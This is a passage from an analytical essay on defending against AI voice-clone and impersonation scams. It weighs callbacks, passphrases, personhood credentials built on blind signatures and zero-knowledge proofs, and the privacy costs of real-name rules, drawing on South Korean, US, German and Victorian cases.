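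In a callback, the listener hangs up and calls the supposed caller on a number they already had. Navy Federal's *Avoid AI scams*, a guide from an American credit union, warns against using any contact details in the message itself. A fraudster who makes the daughter's number appear on her mother's screen doesn't receive the calls her mother makes to that number. The check works however good the voice clone is, and works just as well on impostors who use no AI. That matters because a Gallup survey cited by Arshad found that only 12% of the scams Americans reported involved AI or a deepfake, though victims may not always have noticed.

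Calling back takes a few minutes. It works only if the listener has the right number and the real person still controls the phone and picks up. Companies can get the number wrong even when they are trying to be careful. In a survey of 465 finance professionals by the Association for Financial Professionals, AFP (2026), one respondent described emails in which someone posed as a client and gave new bank details. The staff called to confirm, but they used the number in the email. The company was lucky to lose nothing. Its system failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the real client, and a later wire bounced because the fraudster's account couldn't accept wires.

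Callbacks can also fail when a thief controls the phone. Among firms that had experienced payments fraud, 36% received fraudulent texts from known numbers after someone had compromised the phone. A reply to such a text reaches only the thief, and a call to the number may too.

Fraudsters also work hard to prevent a callback. One call would often end the scam, but a frightened parent may not make it. The story that the police have confiscated the daughter's phone makes ringing it seem pointless. In Arshad's account of the fake kidnapping in California, the man ordered the mother not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to get dressed and leave at once. He promised to release her daughter at a grocery store, and the mother rang her daughter only after she got there and found nobody. Jennifer DeStefano, another American mother, heard a clone of her 15-year-old daughter's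 voice and a demand for ransom. According to Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, the scheme collapsed when she learned that the girl was safe on a ski trip.

### Agreeing on a passphrase

Relatives can agree on a passphrase in advance, while they are calm, and ask for it whenever they get an urgent call. The FBI and Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau recommend this, according to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026). A passphrase costs almost nothing, and it works even if a daughter is calling from a borrowed phone and calling back her own number would fail.

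In the invented example of the daughter's call, a passphrase can restore the confidence that cloning removes. If every impostor uses a clone, hearing her voice leaves only a 23% chance that she is calling. Suppose the real daughter remembers the phrase 80% of the time in a crisis, and an impostor knows it 1% of the time. The correct phrase then multiplies the odds that she is calling by 80 and raises the chance to 96%, the same as her voice alone gave before cloning. A wrong answer lowers the chance to about 6%. But one real daughter in five will give a wrong answer, so the listener should treat it as a reason to hang up and call back, not as proof of fraud.

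People can forget a passphrase, say it where others can hear or give it to a friend who passes it on. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* describes a blogger's suggestion that families instead use an authenticator app, the kind that generates sign-in codes. Every relative scans the same QR code, and all their phones then show the same six digits, which change every 30 seconds. On a call, each side reads out half. An impostor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing three digits, and overhearing an old code doesn't help. But anyone who gets into one relative's app can produce codes for the whole family, and a relative who loses their phone has no code to read out.

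A family passphrase is close to a credential, but the family issues it itself. Family members don't have to show documents to a state or company, and outsiders can't revoke the passphrase or see when the family uses it.

Any passphrase also makes impersonation easy for someone who learns it. Kidpower, a child-safety organisation, has this worry about code words for school pick-ups, where a child may leave with any adult who knows the word. It thinks code words are realistic for some families but often ineffective and possibly dangerous. Adults, meanwhile, have trouble remembering to ask for the passphrase. DeStefano told a US Senate subcommittee that people almost never stop a loved one in despair to check who they are.

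### A second person, a delay or a meeting

Companies can require one employee to prepare a payment and another to approve it. This takes staff time and delays urgent payments. The second approval helps only if the second person checks something the first did not. If each misses one forged request in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the second person only checks that the first filled in the form, the company still pays one forged request in ten.

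A fraudster deceived one company in the AFP survey by taking over a key supplier's mailbox. The fake invoices passed every approval step because they came from the supplier's real account. The fraudster also asked for a change of bank details, which someone entered before the treasury department could confirm it. A callback to the supplier's known number would probably have exposed the fraud, but adding more approvers who relied on the same mailbox would not have. The Hong Kong finance worker at the engineering firm Arup made a similar mistake on the fake video call by treating several familiar faces as separate confirmations.

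Waiting before paying gives people time to discover a fraud. In the Brightwell case, waiting until the daughter's lunch break might have saved the $15,000. Even someone who is 96% sure that a call is genuine can gain from waiting. If a short delay would expose any impostor, it saves an average of 4% of $15,000, or $600, so it is worthwhile as long as delaying a genuine request costs less than $625 ($600 ÷ 0.96). For most bills, a half-hour delay costs far less than that, but to a parent who believes a kidnapper has their child, any delay seems too dangerous. Banks and employers can impose a delay so that it doesn't depend on anyone staying calm, but this will also hold up payments in some real emergencies. A delay alone doesn't help if the victim spends it on the phone with the fraudster.

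Meeting in person is the hardest check to defeat, since nobody can yet fake a person's physical presence. It requires travel and time, so it suits a house purchase better than a call about bail. People can also use the meeting to exchange numbers and agree on a passphrase for later. Meeting proves identity only to someone who already knows the person. A stranger met face to face is certainly human but could still be lying about their name.

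### How much these checks are known to help

People are often advised to use these checks, but there is little evidence on how many do, or whether they lose less money as a result. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, includes a participant whose family adopted code words, without any official guidance, after a neighbour lost $15,000 to a cloned voice. This is only one family, and it is unclear from the account whether an impostor has ever tested their code words.

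The business figures are better, but they mostly measure attacks. Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) cites the AFP survey's finding that 74% of organisations experienced business email compromise in 2025, up from 63% a year earlier. In this fraud, someone poses by email as a supplier or executive, often to redirect a payment. The rise doesn't show that checks are failing, since attempts can increase while fewer succeed.

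AFP estimates that 20% of attempts succeed. Among organisations that experienced payments fraud, 30% recovered more than three-quarters of the money they lost and 20% recovered none. These numbers don't measure how much a callback helps either. Measuring that would require comparing similar firms with and without a callback rule, or running a trial in which a bank added a delay for some customers but not others.

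The survey does show that little of this fraud needs a cloned voice. Of the firms that experienced payments fraud, 70% named fraudulent email as a source and 7% named a deepfake attempt. This strengthens the case for ordinary checks, because a rule that staff must phone suppliers deals with both. But firms have faced email fraud for years, which gave them time to learn this habit, and many still pay impostors.

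### Where the checks run out

The other checks, like callbacks, are hardest to apply to strangers. *BVI* (2026), a proposal for checking callers' claims, gives the example of a woman who calls and says she is from the fraud team at the recipient's bank. The recipient can judge only how she sounds and how well she knows the script, and both are now easy to fake.

A bank's customer can check a call by hanging up and dialling the number on the back of their card. Well-known institutions are therefore hard to verify only when they make the call. Australia has partly addressed this problem for text messages by requiring phone companies to label texts "Unverified" if the sender name is not in an official register. According to *BVI*, no equivalent exists for voice calls. The register is a form of credential, but it applies to organisations that send messages under a name, so a private person can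 still text from an ordinary number without proving anything.

Two private strangers have fewer ways to check each other's identity. Unless a mutual acquaintance introduces them, any number the recipient rings will have come from the stranger, and ringing it later shows only that the same party is still answering. A company dealing with a new supplier can use a callback to catch someone who later impersonates that supplier, but not to discover that the supplier was an impostor from the start.

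The dispute is therefore mainly about first contact. Families and colleagues can protect themselves without general credentials if they keep using callbacks and passphrases. But people have to be willing to deal with each other before they have a stored number or shared secret to rely on. A job applicant, a new customer or a source with a story for a newspaper still needs someone to take a call from a stranger.

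## The case for proving personhood without revealing identity

Someone who takes a call from a stranger often gains little by learning the stranger's name. The moderator of an online forum may only need to know that a thousand new accounts belong to a thousand people rather than to one person using software. Supporters of anonymous credentials argue that a gate can establish this, and hold each person to a limit, without asking for names or recording who anyone is. The basic cryptography for this is about forty years old.

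### Signing without looking

The cryptographer David Chaum introduced blind signatures in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983). They let an issuer sign something without seeing it. *Security without Identification* (Chaum, 1985) explains the idea with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A bank customer writes a random number on a slip of paper and seals it inside. The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account and stamps the outside of the envelope, and the carbon copies the stamp onto the slip. The customer later removes the slip and spends it in a shop.

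When the shop deposits the slip, the bank recognises its stamp and pays the shop. It records the slip's random number so that nobody can cash a second copy. But it can't tell which customer the slip came from, because it stamped many identical envelopes that day without seeing inside them.

The digital version replaces the envelope with a secret number. In a toy example, each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs with the power 7, which it keeps secret, and publishes the power 3 so that others can check its signatures. Raising a number to one of these powers and then the other gives back the original number.

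1. Alice's phone picks a token, 5, and a secret blinding number, 2.
2. It raises 2 to the power 3 and multiplies the result by the token. This gives 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and the phone sends 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer raises 7 to its secret power, gets 28 and sends that back.
4. The phone divides 28 by the blinding number and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on the token 5.
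5. Anyone can check the signature by raising 14 to the power 3. This gives 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The issuer has signed 5 but has seen only 7, and it can't use its records to trace 5 back to a customer. If it also signed 13 for another customer, that record fits the token 5 equally well, because a blinding number of 17 would have turned 5 into 13.

Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33 and work out the secret power. They also accept only tokens in a special format. Otherwise a forger could choose any number as a signature and raise it to the power 3 to get a matching token.

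The issuer's security depends on a mathematical problem that nobody can solve quickly, so an advance in code-breaking could let people forge tokens. But Chaum calls the holder's privacy unconditional, because every record fits every token and no amount of computing can show which record belongs to a given token.

### One credential each

Blind signatures do not stop one person from collecting a thousand tokens. In 1985, Chaum proposed an agency that would issue each person a single "is-a-person" credential after taking a thumbprint and checking that it was not already on file. People would then use a different pseudonym with each organisation. Chaum (1984) wrote in *A New Paradigm for Individuals in the Information Age* that each person could have at most one pseudonym per organisation, and that the pseudonyms would reveal no connection to one another even if every organisation conspired.

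In 2024, Adler and colleagues gave this kind of credential its current name, the personhood credential, and set two requirements for it. The first is that each issuer gives a person only one credential, so the issuer must check at enrolment that the applicant doesn't already have one from that issuer. The issuer must also make credentials expire or recheck holders periodically, so that a stolen or sold credential doesn't work forever. The second requirement is unlinkable pseudonyms. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can connect them, even by pooling their records.

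Because the limit applies to each issuer separately, someone who enrols with five issuers can hold five credentials. Adler and colleagues intend this, because a single issuer for everyone would have too much power over people, while unlimited credentials would let anyone pose as a crowd. But a service that accepts five issuers has to expect up to five accounts from one determined person.

This would still be a great improvement where deception depends on faking large numbers of people. Adler and colleagues cite the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, which received nearly 18 million comments generated by bots. If each credential had allowed one comment, a hundred people working together could have submitted at most a hundred comments per issuer. Bans would also be harder to evade, because a banned user who returned with the same credential would have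 the same pseudonym.

Adler and colleagues rely on the fact that AI in 2024 could neither appear in person nor break the best cryptography. The second limit now needs qualifying, because in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. The companies did not name the algorithms, so there is no public evidence that the weaknesses affect blind signatures. Anyone who broke a blind signature of Chaum's type could forge new tokens but still could not discover who had spent the old ones.

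The pressure to enrol remains even when a credential is anonymous. Adler and colleagues themselves apply the unravelling argument to AI agents, and expect people to suspect any agent that cannot show that a person is behind it. People who give in to this pressure lose less privacy with a personhood credential, because they do not have to reveal their names, but those who refuse one could still come under suspicion.

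### Proving without showing

A site can recognise a blind-signed token it has seen before, so a person who wants unlinkable visits needs a new token for each one. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone use a single credential many times, because it convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a friend who is colour-blind. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, chooses whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours can always tell whether the friend swapped them, but a bluffer has to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

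A person's phone proves mathematically that they hold a credential signed by a particular issuer. It never sends the credential itself, so two verifiers have nothing to compare.

A proof that reveals nothing would also let Alice join the same forum a hundred times. To prevent this, her phone calculates a pseudonym for each site:

pseudonym = f(secret in Alice's credential, name of the site)

The function f always gives the same output for the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards to find the secret. If Alice returns to a site, she has the same pseudonym, so the site's operator can tell that this person already has an account. At another site she has a different pseudonym that looks unrelated. Her phone also proves in zero knowledge that it calculated the pseudonym from the secret in a valid credential, so Alice cannot make one up.

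Slamanig (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, observes that few services have adopted anonymous credentials, even though researchers have studied them for about 25 years and understand them well. One obstacle is fitting them into existing infrastructure; Slamanig's main example is the EU's identity wallet. Slamanig also notes that unlinkability doesn't hide a user's network address and offers little anonymity to someone who reveals an unusual combination of attributes.

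### Alice and the Clear Human Web

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a way for ordinary websites to use the EU wallet to admit only visitors a person vouches for. EU law requires every member state to offer a free wallet by the end of 2026, with identity data that are unique within that state. Asking visitors to show these data at every site would be a bad way to prove personhood, because sites could recognise the same person from one visit to the next and every site would have to register under EU rules before it could ask.

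Porcelli instead places a single registered issuer between the wallet and the websites. Once per period, Alice's browser requests tokens from this issuer. Her wallet shows that she holds valid identity data, without disclosing her name or any other attribute, and supplies a pseudonym it generated for this issuer. The issuer checks that the state has not revoked the data, records how many refills the pseudonym has had, and blind-signs a fixed number, k, of tokens.

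When Alice opens a participating site, the site requests a token signed by an issuer it trusts, and her browser sends one. The site checks the signature against the issuer's published key, confirms that it has not received the token before, and lets her read until the session ends. It does not contact the issuer or the wallet. Unspent tokens expire when the issuer changes its key at the end of the period.

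A dishonest issuer could try to mark Alice by signing her tokens with a key it used for nobody else. Her browser prevents this by accepting only the key the issuer publishes for everyone.

In Porcelli's example, Alice reads three sites, A, B and C. Say she has 100 tokens. She spends one at each site on Monday and a fourth when she returns to A on Friday. Site A learns that a person visited on each day, but the tokens don't show that it was the same person, let alone that it was Alice. If the three sites pool their records, they have four unrelated random numbers. The issuer can't match them to Alice either, because it signed them without seeing them. A crawler that nobody vouches for has no tokens and can't get in, although Alice may give some of hers to a program that reads on her behalf.

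The tokens do much less to limit how many people Alice can pretend to be. She could spend all 100 at site A and look like 100 visitors. The issuer can't lower the limit very far, because the same tokens have to cover all her browsing. Porcelli expects issuers to set k well above what a reader needs. If site A accepted tokens from three issuers with the same limit, she could look like 300 visitors.

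In Porcelli's ideal version, there are no tokens and k is 1. Alice has one pseudonym at each site, so sites A, B and C each count her once. Their combined total still includes her three times, and nobody can correct it without linking her pseudonyms.

Porcelli specifies five properties the system should have and tests each against seven adversaries, including colluding sites, a dishonest issuer, the state, and people who rent out their tokens.

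| Property | With today's wallets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A person vouches for every visitor and every site's publisher | Holds if issuers check properly, but a dishonest one can sign tokens for programs | Proofs straight from the wallet, with no issuer |
| Nobody learns who reads what | Holds for what the tokens reveal, but the state may learn who has collected tokens, and network addresses expose visits | Zero-knowledge proofs from the wallet, and Tor (software that hides network addresses) |
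| Nobody can link two visits | Holds for the tokens, but addresses and timing can give people away | Tor |
| A person appears at most k times per site | Holds for each pseudonym, not for each person | A wallet that limits pseudonyms, then per-site pseudonyms to make k equal 1 |
| A program may act within its owner's quota | Holds | Nothing |

The fourth property is the furthest from being met. Under the current wallet rules, a user can delete the pseudonym they use with an issuer and get a new one. Alice could then present her identity data again under the new pseudonym and collect another 100 tokens. EU planners have kept a limit on pseudonyms as a requirement, but the current design doesn't support it.

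Improving privacy before adding per-site pseudonyms would temporarily make this worse. If the wallet used a zero-knowledge proof to show only that Alice held identity data, the issuer would have nothing to count and could not enforce the limit until pseudonyms were available. A phone can already produce this kind of proof in under a second, but the published version reveals at least one attribute, and the EU's specifications for these proofs do not include pseudonyms.

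For communication, per-site pseudonyms are the most important missing part. Without them, a site cannot recognise a banned visitor and keep them out for the rest of the period, and the issuer never sees what anyone does on a site. A forum could demand a token for each new account, but a banned user could open another account with the next token. Porcelli treats comments, edits and votes as an extension that needs the better wallets. Impersonators and sockpuppets do their harm by speaking, but the version that sites could build soon would mostly check readers.

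Publishers would get a badge in a similar way, by asking an issuer to blind-sign their site's domain name. The badge shows that a person vouches for the site, but not that the person wrote what is on it or that any of it is true.

### Other ways to count each person once

Porcelli relies on state records to stop people from enrolling twice. This excludes people without a wallet and lets a state cut someone off from new tokens by revoking their identity data. Other systems try to verify that each person is unique without relying on the state.

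World, a private operator, uses a device called the Orb to scan a person's eyes. It then checks whether the same irises are already enrolled, using a method meant to keep the iris data private. The person can then prove in zero knowledge that they are enrolled, and a code specific to each context serves as a per-site pseudonym. Porcelli reports that World says it has verified about 18 million people.

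An iris scan shows that somebody enrolled only once, but not that the same person is holding the phone today. World therefore has a face check that runs on the phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World design in which software in a protected part of a cloud server compares faces and signs the result. A zero-knowledge proof ties that result to the holder's credential and to the current request, so nobody can reuse it for another request. The server receives the raw images, so the holder has to trust its protections, which the phone check does not require.

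Iris scans could work across borders and for people whose governments keep poor records. But everyone has to find an Orb to scan their eyes and trust one company's equipment, and people can't replace their irises if the data leaks.

Accounts and phone numbers are much more convenient because most people already have them. PACT, which Mozilla announced in June 2026, builds anonymous credentials into the browser and bases them on things like a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an honest user. Adler and colleagues also find that phone numbers can't show that two users are different people, because one person can easily collect many.

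The protocol behind PACT also gives each credential one code per period, whatever site the holder visits. If Alice used that code at both A and B, the two sites could tell she was the same visitor. To avoid this, she would have to use the credential at only one site per period. Including the site's name in the calculation, as in the formula above, solves the problem.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) proposes counting people in person at regular gatherings called pseudonym parties, since each person has only one body, which can be in only one place at a time. At an event with a few hundred people, everyone enters a closed area before a deadline and the organisers shut the doors. People then leave one by one, each showing a code on a phone. An organiser scans the code, which makes it a valid token until the next party. The organisers publish the list of tokens, and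 anyone who was there can check that it contains no more tokens than there were attendees.

At a party of twenty or thirty, the guests can watch each other. A party of thousands would need several queues, guards at the barriers and many cameras, and parties in different cities would have to happen at the same time so that nobody could attend two. Guests don't show documents or give fingerprints, and someone who loses every possession can go to the next party and start again.

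The obvious drawback is that people must keep attending gatherings, which is a lot to ask for the right to comment on a website. I also think Ford's scheme hides less than it seems to. The tokens are anonymous, but the published films that prove the headcount show attendees' faces. A government that disliked the gathering could identify the people there, even though it couldn't tell which token each of them received.

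### What 23 people wanted from an issuer

Ide and Sharma (2025), in a paper also titled *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed 23 people in October 2024, mostly in the United States, Britain and the EU. They showed each participant a short explanatory video, discussed six uses, from banking to social media, and asked them to sketch a system they would accept.

Most participants trusted governments more than any other issuer in all six settings, with nonprofits next. Some accepted private companies as issuers for social media and AI chatbots. One participant rejected government credentials on social media because they would add "another layer of surveillance", and another feared that a small group of issuers could abuse their power. As a remedy, some participants wanted a single issuer that everyone could trust, while others wanted several that could monitor one another.

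Participants also asked for credentials that expire after a set time, such as 30 days or a year, and prove the holder is a real person without storing sensitive details. Several worried that people would sell or share credentials and suggested repeated face or fingerprint checks.

These wishes are hard to satisfy together. Frequent biometric checks make a credential harder to sell, but each check exposes biometric data because the holder's face or finger has to be compared with a stored record. Comparing them on the holder's own phone reduces the exposure, but the issuer then has to trust the phone. One participant suggested enrolment by video call, with the applicant turning the camera around the room to show that nobody else was there, but this would be as circular as any other enrolment by video.

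The group was small and unusually well educated. Of the 23 people, 87% had a bachelor's degree and 65% had a background in technology, and they were judging an explanation rather than a system they had used. Even in this group, one person preferred to keep using email because she knew what the company stored but couldn't tell how much privacy an iris scan gave her. An unlinkable credential and a traceable one can look the same on a phone screen, so most users will have to rely on someone else to tell them which one they have.

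### A person, but which person?

A personhood credential doesn't show who holds it, so a service can't use it to confirm that someone making a video avatar is using their own face. Adler and colleagues accept this but expect the credential to help indirectly, because a service that catches an impersonator can suspend that person's credential and stop them from opening new accounts.

In the earlier example of the daughter's call, if fraudsters are as likely as daughters to hold a personhood credential, the mother learns nothing about who is calling when the caller shows one. But credentials might indirectly reduce fraudulent calls if phone networks limited the number of strangers each holder could call. If the limits removed three-quarters of the fraudulent calls, and every impostor still used a clone, the chance that the voice was really the daughter's would rise from 23% to 54%.

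That is a real gain for the public as a whole, but 54% is too low to justify handing over $15,000. The gain also depends on fraudsters needing many calls. The criminals who deceived Arup's finance worker needed only one successful video meeting, and any limit loose enough for ordinary users would have allowed it. The gain would shrink further if fraudsters rented other people's credentials, as operators did with keys on a system called Idena.

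A recipient who needs to know that a caller is a particular person needs something tied to that person. Family members can arrange this without an issuer. A daughter's phone can create a secret key and give her mother's phone the matching public key when they meet. On later calls, the mother's phone sends a new random number and the daughter's phone signs it. A voice clone can't produce the signature, and someone who overhears it can't reuse it as they could a passphrase. Chaum's 1985 design treats this kind of public key as a pseudonym for use with one recipient, so the key would not have to identify the daughter to anyone else.

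The signature also has to be tied to the call. Otherwise a fraudster could forward the random number to the daughter's real phone and pass the signature back to her mother. The phones can prevent this by signing the encryption keys for that call. A fingerprint or face check before each signature would make a stolen phone less useful, though someone could still force the daughter to unlock it.

An employer can issue a credential that gives a manager's name and job, which the manager can present at the start of a call. Adler and colleagues allow for people to combine personhood credentials with others like this. Sometimes the job is enough, as when a bank customer needs to know that a caller works in the bank's fraud team but doesn't need the caller's name. For senior staff, the job title can also identify the person, because a company has only one finance director. Even a valid employer credential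 doesn't show that the manager has authority to change a supplier's bank details.

In these cases the recipient learns who is calling, or at least the caller's job, but the phone network and the public don't have to, so the caller has confidentiality rather than anonymity. Legal identity is harder to avoid when the two are strangers with no employer or bank in common. A tenant about to send a deposit to a supposed landlord needs a name to compare with the property register, and someone who has checked the landlord's documents to vouch for that name.

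## The case against identity checks: what anonymity protects

A landlord who asks for a deposit, or a caller who says she is from the bank, claims to be someone in particular, so it is fair to ask for proof. Most people who comment on a news story or ask for advice online make no such claim, and someone who writes under an invented name isn't impersonating anyone. Opponents of identity checks can therefore accept them for landlords and bank callers and still object to making proof of identity a condition of speaking at all.

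A check aimed at a few people also affects everyone else. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues that if the law expects websites to identify teenagers reliably, they will ask adults to prove they are adults. The result, he says, will be "a less private internet for everyone". Likewise, a service that checks legal identities to keep out impostors has to collect the names of its honest users too.

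### Unnamed to whom?

Some people who depend on anonymity only need to keep their names from the public, while others are in danger if any company or official has a record of who they are.

| Speaker | Who must not find out | Is it enough if the platform knows the name but hides it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee reporting wrongdoing | The employer | Often, unless the employer can get a court to order disclosure |
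| Journalist's source in a government | That government | No, if officials can demand the records |
| Survivor of an abusive relationship | A former partner | Yes, until the records leak |
| Dissident | The state | No |
| Person asking about an illness or their sexuality | Family, neighbours or employer | Yes, until the records leak |

This helps explain why supporters and opponents of real-name rules often talk past each other. A supporter's promise that names will never appear in public helps the abuse survivor but not the dissident. The survivor may also prefer a lasting pseudonym that her friends recognise and her former partner doesn't to complete anonymity.

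### Chilled speech and exposed speakers

Identity checks can expose people who have already spoken, for example when hackers publish a platform's records. They can also chill speech by making people stay silent for fear of exposure.

Even a small risk of being identified can deter speech that mainly benefits others. Suppose a nurse knows that her hospital falsifies its infection figures. She gains nothing by posting about it, and would lose $300,000 in earnings if her employer identified her. If she puts the chance of that at 2%, her expected loss from posting is $6,000. She may well keep quiet, although patients would gain far more than $6,000 and her employer probably wouldn't have identified her.

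Better security and prompt deletion of records reduce the exposure of speakers' identities. They reduce the chilling effect on speech only if speakers know about them and believe they work. The chilling effect is also much harder to measure than exposure, which has identifiable victims, because nobody can count the posts people decided not to write.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea had a national real-name rule for five years. According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, the government first asked four large web portals to help develop real-name registration in 2003. In 2004, an amended election law required people to submit their resident registration number, a national ID, before posting on election-related sites.

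Pressure for a wider rule grew around 2005, after online crowds identified and attacked several private individuals. Cho and Kim describe the best-known case in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. A woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, a witness posted photographs of her, and within days strangers had published her identity and her past. Much of the harm came from her being identified, although her attackers were anonymous.

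The wider rule took effect in July 2007. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2023), an English text of the court's 2012 ruling, explains how it worked. Large websites had to verify who users were before letting them post on public message boards. Most sites paid credit-rating agencies to check a user's name against a registration number, phone number or credit card. Sites had to keep the identity records while the post was up and for six months afterwards. The regulator could fine a site up to 30 million won, a little under $30,000, for ignoring an order to comply.

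At first the rule applied to portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 users a day and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Blogs and social networks stayed exempt because the regulator considered them private. Sites did not have to display real names, and most continued to show nicknames.

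The rule was meant to reduce abuse, not impersonation. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) reports that, by the regulator's own count, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008.

Cho and Kim found a clearer effect on one site. They collected just over two million posts, written between 2005 and 2010, from the political forum of a leading portal where people used nicknames, as well as posts from a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. They compared the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions in the 60 days and the six months before and after the law, and checked the results against the same periods a year earlier. The share of these aggressive posts fell on the nickname forum but not on the newspaper forum. The fall was concentrated among frequent posters, while infrequent posters hardly changed.

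However, Poynter (2012) reported that when the researchers followed individual users, they found no significant change in behaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from changes in who was posting. Word counts also miss insults that use unlisted words, and abusive users may have learned to avoid obvious insults.

Cho and Kim found no link between the law and the amount people posted. Activity on one leading forum dipped at first but recovered. This counts against the idea that real-name rules empty public forums, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they silence whistleblowers. The forum averaged 28,114 posts a month, so if one post in a thousand came from someone who could not risk identification, silencing all of them would have removed only about 28 posts a month. Ordinary changes in political news would hide a loss that small. Most large Korean sites also verified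 identities at sign-up before the law required it, so some of the most cautious people may already have left.

In the summer of 2011, hackers stole the registration numbers of 35 million of South Korea's roughly 50 million people. The Open Rights Group's *Online anonymity* uses South Korea as an example of how removing anonymity can make people less secure. Sites had collected these numbers before the country's identity-check law took effect in 2007, so the law was not wholly to blame. But it required sites to keep identity records, and a stolen registration number is useful to anyone who wants to pose as its owner.

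The rule was also easy to avoid. In 2009 Google refused to verify YouTube users and instead turned off uploads and comments for people in South Korea. Users could get both back by changing their country setting.

### Why the court struck it down

Media Today, a small news company, challenged the rule, along with three people who had tried to post anonymously on YouTube and on two news sites. The regulator replied that the rule left anonymous expression intact because the public never saw users' names.

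The Constitutional Court of Korea rejected that defence in August 2012. It held that people may express opinions "anonymously or under a pseudonym without disclosing one's identity to anyone", which includes a website operator. The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim, but unanimously found the restriction disproportionate. Abusive posts had not clearly decreased, users had moved to foreign sites, and foreigners without a registration number could not post at all. The authorities could also trace wrongdoers afterwards, and victims could sue or have posts removed.

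The South Korean court that overturned the real-name rule rejected the argument that it was a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, because the rule did not allow officials to choose posts by their content. JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) mistakenly reported that the court had accepted this argument. The rule failed because its harms outweighed its benefits, so a government with better evidence of benefits might defend a similar one.

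The court's later rulings on identity checks were mixed. In January 2021 it also struck down the election-period rule, according to ElectionJudgments' *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). But Choi, in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*, reports that it upheld checks on public institutions' own message boards by five votes to four, reasoning that these boards differ from ordinary forums.

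### Leaflets, doorsteps and Facebook

The leading American case began in 1988, when Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 under a ban on anonymous campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court overturned the fine by seven votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

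Ohio had argued that names help voters judge what they read. The majority replied that a private citizen's name adds little if the reader doesn't recognize it. It also noted that Ohio had separate laws against false campaign statements, while this ban applied to truthful leaflets too. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought that people usually hide their names to escape accountability. The majority's first reply is weaker today, because a reader can look up a stranger's name in seconds. But an angry reader can use the same search to find out where the writer works, so signing a leaflet is also riskier now.

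*Watchtower Bible and Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) involved something closer to credential-gated communication. The village of Stratton, also in Ohio, required people canvassing door to door for a cause to get a free permit and show it on request. The village said this would prevent fraud and crime. The Supreme Court ruled against it by eight votes to one, partly because the permit would do little to prevent either. Criminals could knock without a permit, or get one under a false name, since nobody verified applicants' identities. Residents could also put up a "no soliciting" sign or refuse to talk. A modern credential with strict identity checks at enrolment would meet the objection about false names, but canvassers would still have to identify themselves to an official before speaking to their neighbours.

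In the United States, someone who wants to sue an anonymous poster can ask a court to order the platform to identify the poster. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out a test that other courts have since used in various forms. The claimant must try to notify the poster, specify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the poster's right to anonymity.

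The American constitution restrains governments, so a private platform may still insist on real names. German law, however, has required online services since 1997 to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is technically possible and reasonable. In January 2022 Germany's highest civil court applied the rule to Facebook, which had made users appear under their everyday names. The decision covers only people who joined before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, and it lets Facebook ask for a real name privately at registration. A public pseudonym may then protect a survivor from a former partner, but not a dissident from a state that can demand Facebook's records.

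### Victoria's proposal to unmask accounts

The Australian state of Victoria proposed identifying speakers only after someone had complained about them. In July 2026 its premier, Jacinta Allan, announced that the state's civil tribunal would be able to make "demasking orders". Her announcement, *Big Tech Must Prevent Hate And Keep Kids Safe* (2026), says these would force social media companies to identify anonymous users accused of vilification. The Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Vilification* (2026) defines vilification as hateful behaviour towards people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation. AAP described the proposal as a first for an Australian state.

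Unlike the Korean rule, this would have left most anonymous users alone. Much depended on details the government had not published. The announcement referred to people "accused" of vilification but did not specify how strong the evidence had to be, the question the *Dendrite* test addresses. Information Age asked Allan what identity information platforms would have to disclose and received no reply before publication.

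Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University in Melbourne, supported the idea but warned Information Age that politicians could redefine hatred to suit themselves. She also feared that abusers could use the law against their victims. Her example was a bullied teenager who never reports the bullying, finally says something hateful in return and ends up in court. An abuser might also file a complaint just to learn who a critic is. The tribunal would need to consider the evidence before disclosing the critic's identity, because finding the complaint baseless later would not restore the critic's anonymity.

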